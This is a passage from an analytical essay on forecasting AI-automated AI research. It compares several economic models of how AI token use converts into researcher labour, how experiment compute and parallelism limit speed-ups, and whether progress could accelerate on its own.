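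That simplification is reasonable when AI is far faster or cheaper than people at a task. It is less safe for month-long projects, where an AI might need more thinking time than a person to succeed. Kwa's other assumptions are deliberately cautious. Kwa assumes that AI never automates all of the research and that faster work on one task can't make up for slow work on another.

Kwa also assumes much lower returns to labour than the AI Futures Model does. Kwa's ranges put α between about 0.1 and 0.35, so automating 99% of tasks makes research 1.6 to 5 times faster. In the AI Futures Model, automating 99% of coding with unlimited AI labour would make coding about 32 times faster, though experiment compute would then limit the effect on research.

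Kwa's model still predicts 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035, with more of the increase coming from compute than from labour. The date of 99% automation depends most on how quickly software improvements get harder to find and on how many more tasks AI can do as it improves. Labour's share of research has little effect on the date because labour and compute both grow quickly. Kwa wanted to avoid relying on time horizons. In the AI Futures Model, one assumption about whether time horizon growth accelerates can move the predicted date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049.

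The table compares the four models' assumptions.

| Model | One unit of AI labour | How copies and speed combine | Where longer thinking enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | An agent that finishes tasks 30 times sooner than the best human | 30 times the speed gives 7, and 30 times the agents gives 3 | The definition of an agent |
| AI Futures Model | A human coder's work on a given task | All coding labour counts as parallel, with λ at 0.5 | The AI's efficiency at each task, and its taste |
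| Davidson and Houlden | At first, a copy as able as the person it replaces | Copies^0.3 × speed^0.5 at first, then everything counts as copies | General software progress |
| METR | None | AI never holds up a task it can do | Only whether AI can do a task |

If new tests showed that AI needs ten times as many tokens for a month-long project as forecasters had thought, the effect would differ between models. Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast would have fewer agents, or the agents would arrive later. The AI Futures Model would need a lower efficiency for long tasks, and Davidson and Houlden's model would need a smaller initial speed-up. Kwa's forecast would not change unless the extra tokens meant that AI could no longer do some of the tasks.

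### Asking researchers

Both the AI 2027 forecast and Davidson and Houlden's draw on interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies, published in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies of each colleague had joined the company, all thinking 30 times faster than a person. The copies were no more skilled than the people and had their own compute to run on, while the compute for experiments and training kept growing as usual.

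| Researcher | Speed-up of a project they had worked on | Speed-up of AI progress overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 to 3 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 8 to 11, possibly much more | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 for three years' worth of progress, 2.5 to 3.3 for ten years' worth |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 for three years' worth of progress, 5 to 10 for ten years' worth |

Most of them said the main constraint was the time and compute that experiments need. They disagreed most about the extent to which better thinking could make up for it. One said that choosing experiments almost perfectly wouldn't be much better than what competent researchers already do. Another thought that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so better selection could help a lot. Estimates of the gain from eliminating bugs in experiments ranged from 5% to a factor of 5.

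The answers were also inconsistent. The geometric mean of the researchers' overall estimates is about 5, but Davidson and Houlden get 14 when they combine the estimates for separate gains. Researcher 3's lowest figures for four separate gains multiply to 400, although some of those gains apply only to the experimental part of a project. Kokotajlo and Lifland had the same problem with their figure of 417. The gains probably overlap, because stopping a failing experiment early saves little if better planning would have avoided it.

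Both forecasts double the 5 to 10 when they estimate software progress alone, since about half of recent AI progress came from compute. The result is still far below the 164 that the same copies would give without experiments. The sample is very small, though, and Forethought found the interviewees through its own contacts and thinks they represent researchers who expect relatively fast progress. The interviews also took place in March 2024, before OpenAI released o1. Because the question fixed the copies' speed and skill, the answers can help estimate what fast researchers could achieve with limited compute, but not how many tokens it takes to match one such researcher.

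### A company with only a week

It is hard to picture 50 years of research happening in one year. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, suggest picturing the reverse. They compare companies with the same total compute but different amounts of labour and time.

Three hypothetical companies each get 10 million chip-years on Nvidia H100s. The ordinary company has 10 million chips for a year. The slow company has 500 million chips, but fewer researchers and only about a week. The automated company has many AI researchers and 50 years, but only 200,000 chips. This is like having researchers who think 50 times faster than people. They experience 50 years of work in one calendar year, but have only a fiftieth of the ordinary company's computing power for each year they experience.

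Most people would expect the slow company to achieve very little in its week, despite its enormous supply of chips. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that anyone who thinks so should also expect the automated company to achieve much more than the ordinary one. Someone who thinks compute is nearly all that matters would have to expect the slow company to do about as well as the ordinary one.

This comparison is a useful check on the claim that extra labour would hardly help, but the slow company has other handicaps. Fifty times as many chips don't make a training run finish 50 times sooner, because moving data between them becomes a bottleneck. A fairer comparison would give every company 200,000 chips for 50 years and vary how much of that time its staff are at work. The ordinary company's researchers would then work for about one month in each year. Today's research methods also suit today's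 mix of people and chips. A company suddenly given only a week would be badly organised for it, while an automated company would have decades to adapt.

The comparison also assumes that gains and losses are symmetrical. In Davidson and Houlden's calculation, making researchers 30 times slower slows progress by the same factor as making them 30 times faster speeds it up. But in the AI Futures Model's formula for experiments, with equal weights and ρ at −0.155, cutting labour 30-fold slows research by a factor of 6.8, while raising it 30-fold speeds research up by a factor of only 4.4. So even if the slow company would do very badly, the automated company's advantage could be more modest.

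### The dispute over Amdahl's law

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the part of a job that can't go faster limits the speed of the whole. If a tenth of the work stays at its old speed, the job can go at most ten times faster. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* applies this to the AI 2027 scenario's multipliers of 25, 250 and 2,000. In a later exchange about the essay, its author gave an example with 200 activities that each take up at least 0.1% of AI research. Suppose AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but is no faster at the last 10. Those 10 make up at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most 100 times faster.

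Greenblatt replied that no such activities would be left at the later milestones. A superhuman AI researcher is, by definition, better than the best people at everything researchers do. He expected mathematics to advance more than 1,000 times faster if a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians worked at 1,000 times human speed. Mathematics also involves many different activities, but he expected this speedup because the copies could do all of them.

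He therefore thinks the serious objection to large multipliers is the shortage of experiment compute, and that an opponent has to show AI couldn't get round it, which he thinks it could. He guesses that the best employee of an AI company gets about ten times as much out of a given amount of compute as the median employee. An AI that was twice as far above the best employee as the best is above the median would then get 100 times as much out of it as the best employee does. The same reasoning applied to Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey gives about 10 times as much. The two figures differ because they rest on different guesses about human researchers, and neither is based on measurements of AI.

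Kokotajlo and Lifland add that choosing better experiments can speed up progress beyond the limit that Amdahl's law seems to set, as it did in the research month. Even if running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up, choosing experiments that are three times as valuable can triple the pace of progress.

The essay's author accepted that the argument about Amdahl's law had depended mostly on misunderstanding the milestones, but still found the very large speed-ups implausible. The disagreement then moved to how long it would take to reach the milestones. If a superhuman AI researcher has to be better than people at every research activity, it can't arrive until AI has mastered the hardest one. That requirement makes the multiplier of 25 easier to defend, but it also weakens the case that four years of human work would be enough to get there.

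A flattening performance curve has the same effect on the forecast. If an AI works 30 times faster than a person for a day and then stops making progress, it hasn't reached the superhuman researcher milestone. A forecaster needs to estimate how long developers will take to make its progress last for months, rather than count it as a superhuman researcher with a low multiplier.

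## How far the conclusions depend on the conversion

If a forecaster underestimates how many tokens an AI needs to do an hour of a researcher's work, falling costs make up for the error within a few years. But if the AI can't do the work because its performance levels off below what is required, however many tokens it uses, then the work requires a better model and cheaper tokens don't help.

### If the work takes more tokens than expected

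Suppose an hour of research takes k times as many tokens as the forecaster assumed. A company's chips can then run only 1/k as many AI researchers. If AI does nearly all the research, the initial progress multiplier is smaller by a factor of k^λ. The company still gets the number of AI researchers in the forecast, but later. If the cost of running one falls g-fold a year, the shortage ends when g^t = k, so the forecast slips by

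t = ln k / ln g

years.

| Error in token count (k) | Fall in multiplier, λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 | Slip in years, g = 3 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 3.2 | 5 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 100 | 4 | 10 | 25 | 4.2 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 32 | 126 | 6.3 | 3 |

Published estimates of g mostly lie between about 3, for better algorithms alone, and somewhat above 10. Davidson and Houlden use an exponent of 0.3 for copies once they allow for experiments. With that exponent, a 100-fold error would cut their median speed-up from 8 to 2. With an exponent of 0.5, the speed-up would fall below 1, which only means that people would still be doing most of the research.

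These figures assume that the extra tokens reduce the number of copies. If the extra tokens instead slow each copy down, and thinking is the only bottleneck, the multiplier falls by the full factor of k.

The delay grows only with the logarithm of the error in the conversion. The upper end of Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's digital workforce was 750 times the lower end, which corresponds to a delay of 2.9 years at g = 10 or 6 years at g = 3. The logarithm also limits the delay caused by diminishing returns. In the earlier example, the AI needed 160 times as many tokens as a person for a month's project and 960 times as many for a six-month project. At g = 10, the month's project takes 2.2 years to become as cheap as the forecaster assumed and the six-month project takes 3 years, a difference of less than a year.

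The effect is worse if hardware stays fixed and AI does all the research. A k-fold error then slows progress by a factor of k^λ at every level of software, so the entire takeoff takes k^λ times longer. If k is 100 and λ is 0.5, a one-year takeoff takes ten years. In practice, the company would keep buying chips and employing people, which would shorten the takeoff.

### If the AI can't do the work at all

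When the curve levels off below the level the task requires, no value of k is large enough, and the delay depends on how fast models improve. METR's time horizons give a very rough estimate of the delay. If a model can manage tasks that take a person 16 hours, and a project would take a person 160, the horizon has to double 3.3 times. That takes about 14 months at the rate since 2023 (one doubling every 131 days), or about 21 months at the average rate since 2019.

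However, these figures assume that the trend continues well beyond the tasks METR has measured. Research may also need a higher success rate than the 50% used to define these horizons. A project could depend on one skill that improves much more slowly than the average, such as recognising that an experiment measures the wrong thing.

If the delay comes from cost, the company can use more chips to run more AI researchers straight away. More chips shorten a delay caused by a ceiling only once the company has used them to train a better model.

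### Two kinds of improvement

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) builds this distinction into a model of AI research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the output per unit of inference compute on those tasks. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) makes a similar split, with the strength of bottlenecks as a third factor.

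Unlike the standard law of motion, the model doesn't let enough weak researchers replace any strong one. Research consists of many tasks, and plenty of work on one only partly makes up for too little on another. Research capacity R can't exceed either of two limits:

R ≤ L + X

R ≤ L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

L is human labour, X is AI labour in units of human researchers, and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less work on another. If σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, AI that can do half the tasks can raise research capacity at most 5.9-fold, however much AI labour there is.

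An error in the token count changes X, so its effect depends on α. Suppose a forecaster expects AI labour to equal 1,000 times human labour, but tokens cost 100 times more than expected, so the true figure is 10 times. The model gives the following results for the two figures, with the capacity of people working alone set to 1.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Capacity expected | Actual capacity | How much slower research goes, λ = 0.5 |
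|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.8 | 4.3 | 1.2 times |
| 90% | 207 | 11 | 4.3 times |
| 99% | 959 | 11 | 9.3 times |

An error in the conversion has almost its full effect on the forecast when AI can do nearly every research task. It matters much less when AI can do only half of them, because human work then limits the pace of research and the AI's token use hardly affects it.

For the same reason, a software intelligence explosion needs both kinds of improvement. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but people still have to do the rest, and they eventually limit the speed of research. If only capability improves, the company spreads a fixed amount of AI labour over more tasks, and that labour can't keep up as ideas get harder to find.

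### Estimating whether progress would accelerate

Tadepalli calculates one version of Davidson and Houlden's r for efficiency improvements and another for capability improvements. The returns to efficiency are how many times the supply of AI labour doubles when total research doubles. The returns to capability are how many times the limit on research from human-only tasks doubles over the same period. Progress accelerates by itself only if both are above 1.

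The returns to efficiency are calculated by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff at leading AI companies about 2.4-fold, and dividing the logarithms of these figures gives 1.07. Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from a range that covers the published evidence.

| | Central estimate | Median of simulations | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
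|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to efficiency | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Returns to capability | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

An explosion therefore occurs in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect noisy historical data. The finding that efficiency is the weaker of the two is more robust, and holds in 80% of the simulations.

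The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. All the other inputs together account for 24%, and the rest depends on combinations of efficiency and the other inputs. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress, but in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

The estimate of efficiency progress combines four very different sources. The one with the most weight tracks the cost of reaching a fixed score on science questions, which better algorithms have cut by a factor of 3.2 a year. Using it alone would give returns of about 1.4. Another source counts only algorithmic gains that don't depend on model size, and using that one alone would give about 0.1. Tadepalli's high-end estimate of input growth counts experiment compute as part of research input, which would lower the central estimate of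 returns from 1.07 to 0.8. The central estimate is too close to 1 to settle whether returns are above or below it.

The same uncertainty affects the delay from a token error. Tadepalli's range for efficiency growth is about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year. With no new chips, a 100-fold shortage of AI researchers would last about 11 years at the slowest rate and 2.3 years at the fastest.

### Where thinking time enters the model

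If an AI can finish a task but needs k times as many tokens as expected, its efficiency is k times lower. The returns to efficiency depend only on how fast efficiency grows, so a constant k cancels out. Underestimating the tokens by a constant factor therefore affects when an explosion happens or how fast it is, but not whether one can happen. The returns change only if the performance curve shifts from one generation of models to the next. For example, if each generation needed far fewer tokens for month-long work than the last, efficiency on that work would grow faster than short benchmarks suggest.

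Tadepalli also counts better work on a task as greater efficiency. If thinking ten times longer makes the result twice as valuable, output per unit of compute falls to a fifth. The longer thinking may still be worthwhile, but only if the company has compute to spare or badly needs the better result.

The curve's ceiling affects the model by limiting the AI's capability. The model assumes that an AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. Thinking longer raises capability if it lets the AI complete longer tasks. But those tasks probably need the most tokens per hour of human work, and the model gives every task the same efficiency. If the curve flattens, the AI would therefore be less efficient on long projects than the model assumes.

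Tadepalli converts time horizons into a share of research by fitting a curve to how long people took on METR's tasks. The central fit implies that each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the remaining work. But the fit relies on 15 tasks of more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours.

Extending the fitted curve implies that an AI with a 16-hour horizon could already do about 88% of research work, and that projects longer than a month make up only 0.6% of that work. These figures are hard to reconcile with the rejected papers that agents produced after six days on unpublished research questions. METR's tasks probably leave out much of what makes long projects difficult.

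With the least favourable fit in Tadepalli's range, projects longer than a month would make up about 11% of the work, and each doubling of the horizon would automate only 30% of what remains. The central estimate of the returns to capability would fall from 3.45 to about 1.4, still above 1. Part of the growth in time horizons also comes from larger training runs, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. With training compute fixed, a tenfold increase in the horizon would take about 31 months instead of 14.

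The model leaves out experiment compute and any explosion driven by better-than-human research taste. It also assumes that AI never automates quite all of the research. Its results describe how AI labour could support an explosion, but a shortage of experiments could still prevent one.

### When more copies stop helping

In the law of motion, doubling the number of AI researchers speeds up research by the same proportion however many there already are. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this can't hold for very large numbers. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of designing, building and testing.

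Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research labour a project can use at once. The limit depends on tools for dividing work, coordinating it and putting the results together, such as software for running teams of agents. Better tools raise the limit, and there are three cases:

- If the limit rises at least as fast as research labour, the standard models are right.
- If it rises more slowly than research labour but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but more slowly.
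- If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Forethought and others have judged the chance of an explosion by whether software has improved faster than research input has grown. In Trammell's model, an explosion on fixed inputs requires this but also depends on how fast the limit rises. Estimates like Tadepalli's 1.07 would need to be combined with an estimate of that rate, and nobody has one. Trammell thinks the limit has seldom mattered in the past because research labour was usually scarcer.

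AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people because they can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs. Trammell therefore expects that switching from human to AI researchers could raise the limit sharply, but a company that kept adding AI researchers could still reach the new limit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests a more gradual constraint, in which AI researchers do the most easily divided work first and λ falls as their numbers grow.

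Trammell proposes measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT train faster, and the same amount of time. The results would show when additional agents start to duplicate work or get in one another's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far those tools raise the limit. Keeping the time fixed separates the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem. The runs by Wang and colleagues, in which average scores fell when teams grew from 64 agents to 100, resemble a small version of this test.

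Such a limit would make longer thinking more valuable, because λ is effectively zero once extra copies add nothing. Suppose a company has enough compute to run a million copies with the minimum useful amount of thinking each, but only 10,000 can work together productively. It could let each of those 10,000 think 100 times longer without losing any useful labour. On the quality curve used earlier to compare copies with thinking, their decisions would be about 2.2 times better.

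The limit on useful copies would also make an error in the token estimate less serious. If that company's AI needed 100 times as many tokens as expected, the company could still run 10,000 copies, which is as many as it could use. This is true only if the AI can produce the extra tokens without delaying the research, for example by following several lines of reasoning at once or by thinking while experiments run.

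### How quickly one generation can build the next

Some steps have to happen one after another. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) studies how long each trip round the feedback loop takes, which he calls the generation time. Models that treat progress as continuous can reach infinite capability in finite time. Ord shows that if progress comes in steps, this can happen only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

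Ord gives an example from a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In the model, AI doubles computing speed in two years, the faster AI doubles it again in one year, then in six months, and so on. Computing speed would become infinite after four years. If instead no doubling can take less than three months, the first ten doublings take five and a quarter years, and speed then keeps doubling every three months.

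Even with a minimum generation time, growth can be faster than exponential if each generation brings a larger proportional improvement than the last. Ord thinks an explosion is more likely to take this form. But long reasoning can raise the minimum. If designing each generation takes a billion tokens of consecutive thought, then at 100 tokens a second each generation would take nearly four months even if training were instantaneous.

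### The gain from each better model

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much more research a company gets done when its AI improves slightly. They measure improvement in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

return to research × gain in research effort per point × points gained from better algorithms > 1

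They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year. The last term is about 6.5, so a tenfold rise in algorithmic efficiency adds about 15 points. Each additional point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence of any productivity gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold. They think this estimate is probably too high, since staff tend to overestimate the benefit. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% a point over the same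 16 points.

Other assumptions could reverse the result. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Anson Ho that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If so, and if research input still triples, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7%. The 9% gain per point is an average, and they expect the gain to be rising. If the whole fourfold improvement had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, the recent gain would be about 17% a point.

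The 9% figure is for AI that still leaves much of the research to people. Tadepalli's higher estimate concerns whether progress would accelerate after AI had taken over nearly all the tasks, so the two don't contradict each other.

Thinking time enters here through inference compute. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if better models need a lot of inference compute to be useful in research, a shortage of it would reduce the benefit of making models better. In one simple version, they write AI labour as

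C^γ × K

where K is inference compute and C is capability, on a scale where each index point multiplies C by about 2.7. Older studies imply that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3, so one point is worth 16% to 35% more inference compute. By that measure, a 100-fold error in the token count is equivalent to a model that is 15 to 31 points worse, or about one to two times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8.

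If the company also divides its money sensibly among people, experiments and AI researchers, the gain per point equals γ multiplied by inference's share of research spending. Even with γ at 0.3, that share would need to be just over half to reach the 15% threshold, and with γ at 0.15 no share would be enough. But the actual share is unknown, and the range for γ combines two studies of different tasks and model generations.

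### Whether labour can replace experiments

An error in the number of AI researchers matters much less if experiments are the bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far research labour can replace compute. They used 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024.

Researchers have looked at how companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to wages. A large rise in compute per employee suggests that compute and labour can replace each other. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage rise in compute per employee when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. If it is above 1, labour and compute are good substitutes, and if it is below 1, a shortage of either limits the value of the other.

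Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58 (standard error 0.34) when they used raw compute as the input. But companies may have bought more compute simply because their models were growing and useful experiments on larger models need more of it. When Whitfill and Wu instead used the number of experiments each company could run near the size of the leading models, the elasticity was −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative value makes no sense in their model, but the estimate is indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing unless they can also run more experiments.

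The table applies this to a 100-fold token error, using their formula with equal weights on labour and compute. The assumption is again that a forecaster expects 1,000 times the original labour but the company gets 10 times.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort expected | Actual research effort | How much slower research goes, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.05 times |
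| 1 | 32 | 3.2 | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 266 | 4.3 | 7.8 times |

If the elasticity is 0.5, unlimited labour can at most double research effort. A forecaster whose estimate of the number of AI researchers is off by a factor of 100 would therefore be off by only 5% on the pace of research.

The elasticity also affects whether progress can accelerate by itself. If it is above 1, an explosion requires λ to be greater than β, as in the simplest version of the law of motion. If it is exactly 1, labour has less influence, so λ times labour's share must be greater than β. If it is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that ideas would have to get easier to find as technology improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible. The compute needed to run one AI researcher appears in their equation for progress but in none of these conditions, so a constant token error again changes the timing but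 not whether an explosion is possible.

The data are too weak to show which of the two estimates is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. As a result, the number of large experiments never changes in their data, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if that number actually changed. The first estimate is also uncertain, because it fell from above 1 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently.

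Better thinking could help even if experiments are the bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu allow for researchers learning about large models from experiments on small ones. If an experiment a thousandth of the size is just as informative, a company can run 1,000 times as many. They treat researchers' skill at this as fixed, so it doesn't affect their conditions. An AI that kept getting better at it would in effect keep adding experiments, and progress might accelerate even with an elasticity below 1.

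### Which assumptions matter most

The table roughly ranks the assumptions by how much they affect three conclusions. The order is partly a matter of judgement, because the results come from models that leave out different things.

| Rank | When AI could do months of research | Initial speed-up | Whether acceleration sustains itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the performance curve has a ceiling below months-long work | Whether labour can replace experiment compute | Whether labour or better choices can replace experiment compute |
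| 2 | How fast the cost of AI thought falls | How many tokens replace a researcher-hour, and whether they make copies fewer or slower | How fast efficiency improves compared with research input |
| 3 | How many tokens replace a researcher-hour | The parallel exponent, λ | How fast the limit on parallel work rises |

A ceiling matters most for timing because the delay it causes has no upper bound. A 100-fold token error delays the forecast by two to four years at the usual rates of cost decline, and by up to 11 years if efficiency grows as slowly as the low end of Tadepalli's range. The delay formula doesn't include λ.

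The assumption about experiment compute matters most for the initial speed-up because it determines how much the other assumptions matter. The token count and λ make little difference with an elasticity of 0.5, but they matter a great deal if experiments aren't a constraint. In that case, with 1,000 AI researchers per human, raising λ from 0.3 to 0.7 makes the speed-up about 16 times as large.

Whether acceleration sustains itself depends on growth rates, so a constant error in converting tokens to researcher-time has no effect on it. Experiment compute again matters most, because an elasticity below 1 can prevent an explosion however fast efficiency improves. The possible exception is an AI that keeps getting better at choosing experiments, a skill called research taste. In the AI Futures Model, research taste affects the length of takeoff more than any other assumption does, while Tadepalli's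 model leaves out superhuman taste. If longer thinking steadily improved taste, thinking time would matter far more than one would estimate from the token count.
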